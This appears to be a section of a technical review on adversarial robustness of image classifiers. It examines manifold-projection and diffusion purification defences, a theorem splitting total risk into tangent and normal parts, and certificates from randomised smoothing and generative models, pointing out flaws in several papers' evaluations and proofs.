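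Jalal and colleagues also trained on such errors. They searched for pairs of codes whose images are close together but are classified differently, and alternated training on these pairs with ordinary adversarial training. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD rose from 89.9% to 96.3% with an L2 budget of 1.5, and from 76.1% to 95.2% with a budget of 2.5. The new network's accuracy was oddly only 1.1 points lower at the larger budget. Athalye and colleagues list accuracy that barely falls as the budget grows among the signs that an attack isn't working properly, so I would want to see results under a stronger attack before trusting these figures.

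The on-surface errors didn't fool the real Defense-GAN because its search usually landed on a slightly different output. An exact projection would have left these errors unchanged, so the defence resisted them only because its projection was imperfect. Jalal and colleagues overcame this by looking for errors that persist when the output shifts a little.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) suggests that reconstructing the input more closely can weaken this kind of defence. The paper compares defences for a classifier that detects glasses in photographs of celebrities. When a GAN reconstructed each photograph from a code that an encoder produced in one pass, the classifier was right on 93.95% of clean photographs and 75.00% of attacked ones. Refining the code by search to match the input more closely raised clean accuracy to 99.37% but lowered robust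 accuracy to 26.37%. With a VAE, clean accuracy was 99.43% and robust accuracy was 0.00%. A model that can reproduce nearly every detail of a photograph can presumably reproduce the perturbation too.

Both original papers considered attacks on the complete defence, but passing the gradient back through a long chain of computations made it useless. When Song and colleagues tried such an attack, it returned the original images unchanged. High accuracy under an attack that fails this way is not evidence of where the errors are.

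When Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN on MNIST, single-step attacks made on a substitute network did more damage than the same kind of attack with full access to the classifier and the defence. The defended classifiers kept 88.4% to 93.6% accuracy in the first case and 95.6% to 98.9% in the second. Extra knowledge shouldn't make an attacker weaker, and Athalye and colleagues treat this pattern as another sign of hidden gradients. They found hidden gradients in seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference.

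### Adding noise and removing it again

Nie and colleagues' own defence, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model. It mixes the input x with random noise u,

√α · x + √(1 − α) · u

and then has the model remove the noise in many small steps before the classifier sees the result. For CIFAR-10 they used a tenth of the full noising process. On the usual schedule, that noise is about five times as long as the longest perturbation allowed by a budget of 8/255.

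One theorem shows that adding more noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. But too much noise destroys the images' content, so the amount has to be a compromise. A second theorem gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. This bound is never smaller than the size of the attack perturbation, so it doesn't show that purification brings an image any closer to the original.

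This is quite different from orthogonal projection. Suppose images vary around their average with a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, both roughly normally distributed, and the noise has a variance of 0.1 in each. The best guess at the clean image keeps a fraction

variance / (variance + noise variance)

of the noisy image's deviation from the average. This is 91% in the first direction and 1% in the second, and a perturbation survives in the same proportions. So far this resembles a projection with a soft edge. But a diffusion model doesn't return the best guess. It draws at random from the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, and together with the added noise this moves the result by about 0.4 in the high-variance direction. A tangent perturbation of 0.1 in that direction is mostly still there, but the random movement is four times as large. DiffPure can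 therefore protect against tangent perturbations as well, and its success would not show that the normal part did the harm.

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy at 8/255 on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured 46.84% with better gradients and an attack that averages over the defence's randomness. A guided variant, which steers the denoising to restore the image more faithfully, dropped from 75.59% to 24.06%. Steering the output towards the input may bring back some of the perturbation, much as a longer search did for Defense-GAN. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports that guidance nevertheless became the focus of research, and that guided methods still lack basic recommendations for evaluation.

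Randomness is also probably less important than it first looked. When Nie and colleagues removed the noise along a deterministic path, robust accuracy was only 39.86%, about 31 points below their result for the random version. Lee and Kim's figure for the random version is only 7 points above the deterministic result. The attacks differed, but much of the original gap may have arisen because a random defence is hard to attack.

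Purification worked much better against small perturbations. For an L2 budget of 0.5, Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% robust accuracy, and Lee and Kim measured 79.45% under their strongest attack. Much smaller perturbations usually fool an undefended network. This result fits the off-manifold hypothesis and the explanation of Ford and colleagues equally well, because a denoiser followed by a classifier is itself a classifier that is robust to noise.

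### Would a better model of the manifold be enough?

These results refute the claim that projecting onto a learned surface is enough to make a classifier robust, but they don't refute the off-manifold hypothesis. Exposing a hidden gradient removes evidence that seemed to support the hypothesis but adds none against it. The errors on the GAN's surface would count against it if that surface were the real manifold, but a GAN trained on digits can also generate shapes that nobody would write.

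Kindermans and Staats consider the idea behind such defences sound, and blame the failures on the difficulty of learning a good manifold. Their main experiments on Squiggles include no projection defence, but we can use the figures to predict how one would perform.

A pixel attack of 0.15 leaves the attacked picture at most 0.15 from the clean curve. The true curve nearest the attacked picture is therefore also within 0.15 of it, and so at most 0.30 from the clean curve. Projection would thus give the classifier a genuine curve very similar to the original. The classifier rarely errs on such curves, since its accuracy was still 94.8% under the most damaging attack on the code. Perfect projection should then raise accuracy under an ordinary pixel attack from 12.86% to near 94.8%. An attacker who planned for the projection might push accuracy lower, because the attack on the code probably missed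 some errors.

The two spheres in 500 dimensions give the opposite result. Projection there requires no learning, only rescaling a point to the nearer radius. Yet a perfect projection would leave in place all the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found on the inner sphere. Learning the manifold therefore can't be the only obstacle, since the classifier also has to be right almost everywhere on it.

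If poor generative models were the main problem for photographs, better ones should help. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy after re-evaluation rose from 9% with PixelDefend, which uses a PixelCNN, to 46.84% with DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model. This gives some support to Kindermans and Staats's view, but DiffPure also adds a lot of noise, which PixelDefend does not. A useful control would add the same noise and pass the image straight to a classifier trained on noisy images. If that classifier were about as robust, the model of the manifold would have contributed little.

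## Whether low tangent risk and low normal risk imply low total risk

A classifier could resist nearly all perturbations along the data manifold and nearly all perturbations perpendicular to it, yet fail when an attacker combines the two. Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem that limits the risk these combinations add, but only if another kind of risk is also small. In their counterexample, this extra risk is close to 100% while the others are close to zero.

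### Four risks and an extra term

In their setting, the data lie exactly on a manifold, which need not be known, and belong to two classes. Each risk is the share of inputs for which the classifier makes an error somewhere within the attacker's reach:

| Risk | Where the attacker may move the input |
|---|---|
| Standard | Nowhere |
| On-manifold | To any point of the manifold within ε |
| Normal | Up to ε, perpendicular to the manifold |
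| Total | To any point within ε |

Any label other than the original input's counts as an error, even if the attacker has moved the input into the other class. A perfect classifier can therefore have positive on-manifold risk, because some inputs lie close to the other class.

Total risk is at least as large as each of the other three at the same budget, since an unrestricted attacker can use any perturbation that a restricted one can. The upper bound needs an extra term, the nearby-normal risk. It counts inputs that resist normal perturbations up to ε and on-manifold perturbations up to 2ε, but have a vulnerable neighbour: a point of the manifold within 2ε that a normal perturbation can push across the decision boundary. The theorem is

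total(ε) ≤ standard + normal(ε) + on-manifold(2ε) + nearby-normal(ε)

If the normal risk is exactly zero, the nearby-normal risk is zero too, which leaves

total(ε) ≤ standard + on-manifold(2ε)

The manifold must be smooth and compact (closed and bounded), distances must be measured in L2, the classifier's score must vary continuously, and the decision boundary must not contain a solid region. The perturbation budget must also be small enough that every point within that distance of the manifold has a single closest point on it. On a circle of radius 1, the limit is 1, because the centre is equally far from every point of the circle. A flat manifold has no limit.

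### The proof in four cases

Suppose an attacker moves an input x by at most ε to a point x′, and the classifier mislabels x′. One of four things must be true:

- The classifier also mislabels x, which counts towards standard risk.
- It labels x correctly, and x′ is perpendicular to the manifold at x. This counts towards normal risk.
- The perturbation is diagonal, and the classifier mislabels x″, the point of the manifold closest to x′. Since x is within ε of x′, so is x″, and x″ is therefore within 2ε of x. This counts towards on-manifold risk at the doubled budget.
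- The perturbation is diagonal, but the classifier gives x″ the same label as x. The step from x″ to x′ is then a normal perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, so x has a vulnerable neighbour.

The doubling usually allows more distance than necessary. On a flat manifold, x″ is at most ε from x, and on the unit circle with a budget of 0.1, it is at most 0.1001 away.

If normal risk is zero, the last case can't arise, because a continuous score that changes sign between x″ and x′ also changes sign above every point in a small patch around x″. The classifier would then make normal errors on the whole patch, so normal risk would be positive.

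### A classifier that fails only on the diagonal

For the counterexample, Zhang and colleagues spread the data evenly over a line segment of length 1 in the plane and give every point the same label. The classifier is correct everywhere on the segment, so standard and on-manifold risk are both zero at any budget. Its decision boundary runs 1 unit above and below most of the segment, but dips to a height of ε/2 over n intervals, each 1/n² long.

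With n = 10 and a budget of 0.2, ten narrow intervals of length 0.01 alternate with eleven wide ones of length 0.082. The boundary is 0.1 from the narrow intervals. A normal perturbation of up to 0.2 can cross it only from the narrow intervals, so normal risk is 10 × 0.01, or 10%.

The midpoint of the segment, 0.5, is in the middle of a wide interval. Moving straight up from it by 0.2 causes no error, and moving along the segment never does. But the nearest narrow interval is only 0.041 away, so moving 0.041 sideways and 0.1 up reaches the boundary with a perturbation of length √(0.041² + 0.1²), or 0.108. Even from the two ends of the segment, the farthest points from any narrow interval, a perturbation of 0.129 is enough. Total risk is therefore 100%. Standard, normal and on-manifold risk add up to 10%, and nearby-normal risk accounts for the other 90%.

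With n = 100, normal risk falls to 1%, but total risk is still 100%. The tangent part of the perturbation also shrinks. From the middle of an interior wide interval, the attacker moves 0.0049 sideways and 0.1 up, so the perturbation is 99.8% normal by squared length. Yet the attack fails if the tangent part is removed. A large normal share therefore doesn't guarantee that the normal part would work alone, and a network that resists exactly normal perturbations may still be vulnerable to almost normal ones.

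### Exactly zero and nearly zero

Low on-manifold risk and a small but positive normal risk don't guarantee low total risk. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that total risk can be positive even when normal and on-manifold risk are both zero, but their counterexample doesn't show this. Its normal risk is 1/n, which approaches zero without reaching it, and by their own theorem, total risk is zero when standard, on-manifold and normal risk are all exactly zero.

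The simpler bound requires normal risk to be exactly zero. If a classifier mislabels an input, continuity means that it also mislabels nearby points in the normal direction, so the input counts towards normal risk. Normal risk is therefore at least as high as the ordinary error rate, and the simpler bound applies only to a classifier that makes practically no ordinary mistakes. An MNIST network with 99.24% test accuracy, for example, has a normal risk of at least about 0.76%.

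The proof also assumes that every patch of the manifold, however small, contains some of the data's probability. The theorem doesn't list this condition, and without it the abstract's sentence can be literally true. Suppose the data cover a segment from 0 to 1 except for a gap between 0.4 and 0.6, and the boundary dips to a height of 0.05 only between 0.45 and 0.55. No data point is below the dip, so standard, on-manifold and normal risk are all zero. But an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can reach the dip by moving diagonally from 36% of the data. Real datasets may well have such gaps between classes.

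The counterexample depends on a boundary that changes height over very short distances. If the boundary and the manifold are both flat within the attacker's reach, low tangent and normal risk imply low total risk at a smaller budget. Let m be the classifier's margin at an input, and let a and b be the lengths of the tangent and normal parts of its gradient. If no tangent or normal perturbation of length up to ε changes the answer, then m is greater than both εa and εb. The whole gradient has length √(a² + b²), which is less than √2 · m/ε, so no perturbation shorter than ε/√2, about 0.71ε, can change the answer.

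In very high intrinsic dimension, though, total risk can far exceed normal risk no matter how the vulnerable points are arranged. Suppose that 1% of the points on the unit sphere in 500 dimensions have a normal error at a height of 0.1. The geometric result that Gilmer and colleagues used implies that at least about half of the sphere is within 0.10 of such a point. A diagonal perturbation of about 0.15 therefore fools the classifier on about half of all inputs, while normal risk at that budget can be as low as 1%. The effect is much weaker in the 9 to 38 dimensions usually quoted for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, where the nearby-normal risk depends on how widely the vulnerable points are scattered.

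### Experiments where the manifold is known

To check the bound, Zhang and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 points from a circle, divided into two or four arcs of alternating class. They also trained small networks on 1,000 points from a flat square in three-dimensional space, divided by one or two curves. The table shows some results for networks trained on normal perturbations.

| Data | Budget | Total risk | Standard | Normal | On-manifold, doubled budget | Estimated bound |
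|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, two arcs | 0.1 | 7.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 13.3% | 16.5% |
| Circle, two arcs | 0.3 | 19.8% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% | 45.1% |
| Circle, four arcs | 0.3 | 39.4% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 65.2% | 100% |
| Square, one curve | 0.8 | 23.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 23.3% | 40.8% |

The bound held in every experiment, but it was often more than twice the measured risk, and for four arcs it reached an uninformative 100%. The attacks used L-infinity budgets, which allow longer perturbations than the L2 budgets in the theorem.

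These datasets also barely test the interesting part of the theorem. On the circle with two arcs, 19.4% of the points lie within 0.3 of the other class, so even a perfect classifier would have a total risk of 19.4% at that budget. The measured risk was 19.8%, so nearly all the successful attacks changed the true class. Ordinarily trained networks had the same total risk as those trained on normal perturbations, as expected if there was so little normal vulnerability to remove.

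### Why measured risks don't give a guarantee

The inequality gives an upper bound on total risk only if every term on its right-hand side has an upper bound. An attack gives only a lower bound on a term, because it can miss errors. The sum of these lower bounds may be above or below the true total risk.

PGD's risk estimates can be far too low on the square. When Zhang and colleagues moved the end points of ordinary PGD back to the square, they measured an on-manifold risk of 23.3% at a budget of 0.8, while a grid search over the square found 70.2%. PGD also underestimated total risk. For the ordinarily trained network, its estimate fell from 27.0% at a budget of 0.6 to 23.3% at 0.8, although the true risk can't fall as the budget grows.

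The normal risks also look too low. At a budget of 0.2 on the same data, normal risk was 1.0% and standard risk was 2.0%, but the paper's definitions don't allow normal risk to be lower than standard risk. Zhang and colleagues trained on normal perturbations at a random distance within the budget instead of searching for the worst distance. If an error begins at 90% of the budget, a random distance will reach it only one time in ten.

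In the longer version of the study, *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness*, the team turned to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. They used an autoencoder for the manifold, ResNet18 classifiers, and a search based on tangent-normal regularisation to find the perturbations. They could not calculate the nearby-normal risk, so they compared total risk with the sum of the other three terms. With L2 budgets of 1.5 for the grey images and 0.25 for SVHN, the sum was larger than total risk on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN but smaller on MNIST. With L-infinity budgets of 0.3 and 8/255, to which the theorem doesn't apply, it was smaller on two of the three datasets:

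| Dataset | Total risk | Standard | On-manifold | Normal | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.97% | 0.76% | 2.62% | 56.54% | 59.92% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 98.62% | 5.22% | 8.30% | 86.33% | 99.85% |
| SVHN | 98.00% | 3.26% | 9.88% | 18.43% | 31.57% |

The team suggests that the L2 result on MNIST arose either because the nearby-normal risk is very large or because the restricted attacks missed many errors. The second explanation seems more likely. In the dimpled manifold experiments, attacks confined to normal directions had to go only 1 to 3% farther than unrestricted ones, so normal risk should usually be close to total risk. An SVHN network that an unrestricted attack fools 98% of the time probably has a normal risk far above 18%.

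The search method, which tries one normal direction after another, could explain the difference. If the directions were random, even the best of 1,000 would have only about a seventeenth of its length along the gradient of an SVHN network, so the attacker would have to move about 17 times as far as along the gradient itself. The tangent directions on SVHN are also doubtful, because only 1% of the autoencoder's reconstructions were within the perturbation budget of the original image.

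The theorem could give a guarantee if someone proved upper limits for all its terms, including the nearby-normal risk. *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness* suggests that reducing normal risk may improve robustness without lowering accuracy. But in the counterexample, cutting normal risk from 10% to 1% does not lower total risk.

### A proof that gives the attacker too little choice

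During training, Xian and colleagues penalise adversarial examples for leaving the manifold of their class. They claim that the average loss under unrestricted attack is at most their training objective plus an amount proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty, but their proof doesn't establish this bound.

The proof divides attacked examples into those that stay near the manifold and those that end far from it. Data points rarely lie far from the manifold, so the proof concludes that attacks ending there contribute very little to the average loss. This treats the probability that a data point lies in a region as the probability that an attack ends there. An attacker starts from an ordinary image and chooses the end point, so every attack may end in a region that contains no data. In the line-segment example, the probability that a data point lies off the line is zero, but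 every successful attack ends off the line.

The proof also gives the penalty the wrong sign. It adds the penalty, but in training the attacker maximises the loss minus λ times the squared distance from the manifold. With the correct sign and a large λ, the objective can be low even when a distant attack causes a high loss. Suppose the worst perturbation of an image has a loss of 5 and a squared distance of 2 from the manifold. With λ = 0.1, it contributes 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 to the objective. With λ = 10, it would contribute 5 − 20 = −15, so the attacker would choose a milder perturbation in training, and the objective could be close to zero even though the classifier's loss under the real attack would still be 5.

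A correct version of the argument would add λ times the squared distance of the worst attack, which can grow with λ instead of shrinking. In their abstract, Xian and colleagues claim a bound only for regions where data are common, but even there the correction should be proportional to λ. Their measured gains under AutoAttack don't depend on the theorem.

### A theory of how total risk grows

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, studies total risk without dividing it into tangent and normal risk. The theory starts from the escape energy of each point on the manifold, the size of the smallest perturbation that takes the point to the decision boundary. For correctly classified data and unrestricted attacks, total risk at budget ε is the share of points with escape energy at most ε.

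The main result describes how this share grows. If the budget rises by a small amount t, the newly vulnerable share from one region of the manifold is proportional to t^γ, where

γ = (m − d)/β

Here m is the dimension of the manifold, d is the number of directions along it in which escape energy stays constant to a first approximation, and β measures how steeply escape energy rises in the other directions (1 for a linear rise, 2 for a quadratic one). In the ordinary case, d = m − 1 and β = 1, so risk grows in proportion to t. Around an isolated weak point on a 20-dimensional manifold, with d = 0 and β = 1, doubling t multiplies the vulnerable share by 2^20, or about a million. A risk close to zero at one budget can therefore be very weak evidence about the risk at a slightly larger one.

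Total risk also rises suddenly in the line-segment example. The boundary built for n = 10 and a budget of 0.2 has zero total risk at any budget below 0.1, but 93% at 0.11, where normal risk is still 10%. Huang's growth law doesn't cover the start of this rise, because it excludes regions where escape energy is constant, such as the narrow intervals. The law gives the amount of vulnerable data if escape energy follows a regular power law near each point. It doesn't show that trained networks have this regularity.

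Huang also compares the perturbation an attack uses with the escape energy. An attack follows local information, usually a gradient, which may point away from the shortest route to the boundary. The simplest case assumes an L2 budget, no wasted movement and a remaining distance that falls by 1 per unit moved in the best direction. An attack that always stays within 60 degrees of that direction then needs at most twice the escape energy, since cos 60° is 0.5. This limit grows without bound as the allowed angle approaches 90 degrees. An attack can therefore fail within its budget even when a shorter successful perturbation exists, which is another reason to treat measured risks as lower limits. Turning the inequality into a guarantee would require knowing the remaining distance to the boundary along the attack's whole path, and the theory provides no way to calculate that distance for a trained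 network.

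## Certificates built on a learned manifold

Attacks can miss errors, so a guarantee needs a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the classifier's output. The proof must apply to the classifier as deployed, which sees only the attacked input, not the clean one. Two of the methods below have trouble meeting this requirement.

A classifier's output can be constant around an input and still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof holds out to a given distance.

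### Randomised smoothing

Most of these certificates use randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, scaled to ImageNet with a tight guarantee. A smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise to the input many times, runs an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the noise's standard deviation in each coordinate, p_A the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. No perturbation with an L2 length below

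R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. In practice, p_B is usually set to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which gives R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.25 and the network labels at least 99% of the noisy copies "horse", R is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. At 90%, it is 0.32.

This is the linear formula of Ford and colleagues, with 1 − p_A as the error rate in noise. The proof of the smoothing theorem shows why it is a guarantee here. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers with the same p_A, the probability of the original answer falls most for a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. For every classifier with that p_A, the probability is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R.

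Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit on p_A from random samples. The studies below that use smoothing accept a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying an image. Sampling also limits the radius: with 10,000 noisy copies, R can't exceed about 3.2σ even if they all get the same label.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an L2 distance of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% ordinary accuracy. At a distance of 3, they certified 12%. They also proved that the ball of radius R is the largest region anyone can certify from the class probabilities alone. Knowing the data manifold can therefore enlarge the region only by changing the classifier or the noise.

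### Discarding the perpendicular directions

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, changed the classifier. They first project each image onto the top p principal components of the training data. If these components are the columns of a matrix U, the image x becomes a code Uᵀx of p numbers. They add the smoothing noise to this code, turn each noisy code back into an image and classify it. An attacker who adds δ to the image changes the code to

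Uᵀ(x + δ) = Uᵀx + Uᵀδ

If δ is perpendicular to all p components, Uᵀδ is zero, so the code and everything computed from it stay the same, however large δ is. Any other perturbation moves the code by ‖Uᵀδ‖, and the smoothing theorem covers shifts up to R. The certified region therefore contains every δ with ‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R. It is a ball in the p directions that the projection keeps and is unbounded in all the others.

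If the projection keeps the first two of three coordinates and R is 0.5, the region includes the perturbation (0.3, 0.2, 40), because its first two coordinates have a length of 0.36, which is less than R. Since the region includes diagonal perturbations like this one, it avoids the gap between separate tangent and normal risks, which the risk decomposition theorem accounts for with an extra term.

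The argument assumes that the surface is flat. On a circle of radius 1, a perpendicular step of 1.5 from (1, 0) towards the centre ends at (−0.5, 0), and the nearest point of the circle is (−1, 0), directly opposite the starting point.

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Components kept, of 3,072 | 450 | 150 |
| Accuracy, ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy, projected smoothing | 85.8% | 91.4% |
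| Median certified volume, ordinary smoothing | 10^−4377 | 10^−4280 |
| Median certified volume, projected smoothing | 10^−3175 | 10^−1578 |

(The volumes are relative to the cube of all possible images, and those for projected smoothing are lower bounds.)

A gain of 1,202 orders of magnitude in certified volume on CIFAR-10 is equivalent to making the region about 2.5 times as wide in each of the 3,072 dimensions. On SVHN the equivalent factor is 7.6. The actual gain is entirely in the discarded directions. In the kept directions, the certified radii were about the same as for ordinary smoothing, and an attacker can perturb the input along those directions. A classifier that ignored half the pixels would also have a huge certified volume, whether or not those pixels mattered.

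### Are the discarded directions dangerous?

Pfrommer and colleagues attacked a network that had no projection, using only perturbations perpendicular to the components that hold 99% of CIFAR-10's variance (95% for SVHN). The attacks succeeded far more often than random noise of the same size, so the network was vulnerable in directions in which the data varies little.

But these attacks needed roughly four times the L-infinity budget of ordinary PGD to succeed as often. On CIFAR-10, they could use about 2,450 of the 3,072 directions. For a linear classifier with random weights, losing the other 620 would increase the L2 distance needed by only about 12%. This network therefore looks less sensitive to a typical low-variance direction than to a typical high-variance one. Part of the difference may come from the attack, which took 5 steps instead of 40, and from the network's training on noisy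 images, which tends to reduce sensitivity to low-variance directions.

A second test limited the L2 norm of the perturbation's high-variance part and the L-infinity norm of the whole perturbation. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack.

| Limit on the high-variance part | Ordinary smoothing, 8/255 | Ordinary smoothing, 32/255 | Projected smoothing, either budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 59% | 79% |
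| 0.25 | 65% | 50% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 39% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 34% | 20% | 35% |

A larger overall budget did not hurt projected smoothing, as the proof predicts. A larger high-variance part did hurt it, and at 8/255 projected smoothing was only one to four points better than ordinary smoothing. Most of the damage at that budget came from the 450 directions that the projection keeps. Many of these must be normal to the manifold, as with Xiao and colleagues' top 500 components.

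The certificate is valid for any set of perpendicular unit vectors, even random ones, so a bad approximation of the manifold lowers accuracy but never invalidates the proof.

### Noise shaped by neighbouring images

Niazi and colleagues keep the classifier but change the noise, making it strongest in the directions where an image's nearest neighbours vary most. The certified region becomes an ellipsoid whose half-axis in a direction with variance λ is r√λ, where r is the radius from the smoothing formula. With r = 0.5, the half-axis is 1 where the variance is 4, and 0.05 where it is 0.01. The region has no width in directions where the neighbours don't vary. This is deliberately the reverse of projected smoothing, because they want to certify robustness to natural changes, such as a slightly larger lesion in an X-ray, rather than to adversarial noise.

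For a network that detects smiles in CelebA photographs, the manifold method reached 92% certified accuracy at σ = 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. But the same σ means different amounts of noise in the two methods, and the network had not been trained on noisy images. Ordinary smoothing also scored 45% at σ = 1, which suggests that the network was assigning the same label to nearly every noisy face. The test used only 100 photographs.

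Another problem is that the proof of the guarantee keeps the noise fixed at the shape chosen for the clean image while the attacker changes the input. In use, the method would choose the noise from the neighbours of whatever image it receives, and an attacked image may have different neighbours, so the proof doesn't cover the classifier as used. Pfrommer and colleagues raise the same objection to ANCER, an earlier method that optimises an ellipsoid for each image. Small perturbations may rarely change the neighbours by much, but a certificate has to hold when they do.

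### Allowed changes from a conditional VAE

Fog or a change of lighting can alter every pixel by a large amount, so no small L2 ball contains it. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn such changes from pairs of images, one original and one altered. They train a conditional VAE whose decoder g receives the original image x as well as a code z. The allowed changes to x are then all the images g(z, x) with a code no longer than ε. (They first rescale the codes so that this set is a ball.)

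They want the learned set to meet two conditions:

- **Necessary subset:** for each real altered image, the set contains an image within a small distance δ of it.
- **Sufficient likelihood:** random codes from the set give real altered images at least a stated average probability.

Wong and Kolter prove that a conditional VAE meets both conditions if training makes its loss low enough. The set could still contain images that no real fog or lighting would produce. Neither condition excludes such images, and Wong and Kolter point out that the training isn't guaranteed to exclude them either.

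The certificate adds noise to the code instead of the pixels. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption at the highest severity. The three radii in the table cover 25%, 50% and 75% of the codes of real corrupted images.

| Noise in the code (σ) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
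| 0.84 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

The 86.7% at radius 2.7 equals the network's clean accuracy and is higher than its accuracy on corrupted images, so it may be a copying error. Wong and Kolter chose each σ so that the largest radius it allowed was one of the three in the table. An image reaches that radius only if all 10,000 of its noisy versions get the same label, which explains the steep drops. In a second experiment, a network labelled the material at each pixel in photographs of rooms under different lighting. It was right for 30.7% of pixels, and Wong and Kolter certified 12.4% at a radius that covers half of the real lighting changes.

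These proofs cover only the decoder's outputs. A real foggy photograph is usually close to one of those outputs but not identical to it, so a classifier could pass on every output and still fail on the photograph. The reported approximation error for CIFAR-10 is 0.005. If this is a mean squared error per coordinate, the typical L2 distance between an image and its approximation is √(0.005 × 3,072), or about 3.9, nearly eight times the usual adversarial budget of 0.5.

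The second difficulty resembles the one with locally shaped noise. With ordinary smoothing, adding a perturbation u and then noise z is the same as adding u + z at once. The proof relies on this, but a decoder need not behave that way. In the published procedure, the decoder starts from the input image, so a foggy photograph gets random changes on top of its fog. The proof concerns random changes to the code of the *clean* photograph. The procedure and the proof agree only if the learned changes add up like ordinary noise, which neither condition requires.

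### Proofs along a line of generated images

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, avoid this problem by verifying an ordinary, unsmoothed classifier on a generator's outputs. They encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image, and draw a straight line between the two codes. Decoding the points along the line gives images of a head gradually turning. They then try to prove that the classifier gives the same answer to a question such as "is this person bald?" for all of these infinitely many images.

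Their verifier follows the line through both networks, layer by layer. A linear layer keeps a segment straight, while a ReLU layer bends it wherever a coordinate crosses zero, splitting it into several segments. Tracking every segment is exact but can exhaust a graphics card's memory, so the verifier replaces groups of short segments with a box that contains them. Anything it proves is still true, but it may fail to prove some true properties because the box also contains points that are not on the path. Methods that enclose the whole path in a single convex region do much worse, since that region includes the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end images, which isn't a plausible face.

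When the answer changes along the line, the verifier bounds the fraction of the line where the answer is correct. It weights each segment by its share of the original line, and each box by the combined share of the segments it replaced. The lower bound is the total weight of the pieces where the answer is certainly correct, and the upper bound also includes the pieces where it may be correct. These bounds are certain, unlike estimates from random samples, even though the method is called "probabilistic certification".

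On CelebA, Mirman and colleagues proved that at least 32 of 40 attributes stayed the same for one face throughout the turn. When they added a moustache instead, they proved this for 30 attributes, including "bald" and "young". The answer for "no beard" was correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line. This bound is precise, but an attacker could still choose a point from the other 16.5%.

The published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021), calls the verifier GenProve. Two later papers, *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (Hanspal, 2023) and *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su), also use a latent space to define the inputs to verify. A proof along a single line in a latent space with 32 or 64 dimensions leaves almost all nearby codes unchecked.

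### Diffusion models inside a smoothed classifier

The smoothing theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, so it can begin with a denoiser. In diffusion-denoised smoothing (Carlini et al., 2022), a diffusion model denoises each noisy copy in a single step before an ordinary classifier labels it. The L2 certificate remains valid even if the diffusion model has learned the manifold badly, but a better model helps the classifier label noisy copies correctly, which raises p_A and therefore the radius. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) describes diffusion-based methods as the best-performing kind of randomised smoothing, but says they require a lot of computation.

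The denoiser's mistakes still matter for accuracy. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the denoised image is

x + σ(e − ê)

where e is the noise in units of σ and ê is the model's estimate of it. On CIFAR-10, the gap between clean and denoised images grew with σ, so the classifier had to label images unlike those in its training data. Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for the noise that led to the most harmful denoised images and trained the classifier on them. They report higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

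### Which attacks each proof covers

| Method | Changes covered | If the model of the data is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing | All perturbations shorter than R | Smaller radius or lower accuracy |
| Projected smoothing | All perturbations whose kept part is at most R | Lower accuracy |
| Noise shaped by neighbours | Combinations of differences between neighbours, with the noise held fixed | The proof may cover unnatural changes |
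| Learned perturbation set | Decoder outputs with short codes, with the original image held fixed | The proof may miss real changes |
| Verification along a line | Generator outputs on that line | The proof may miss real changes |

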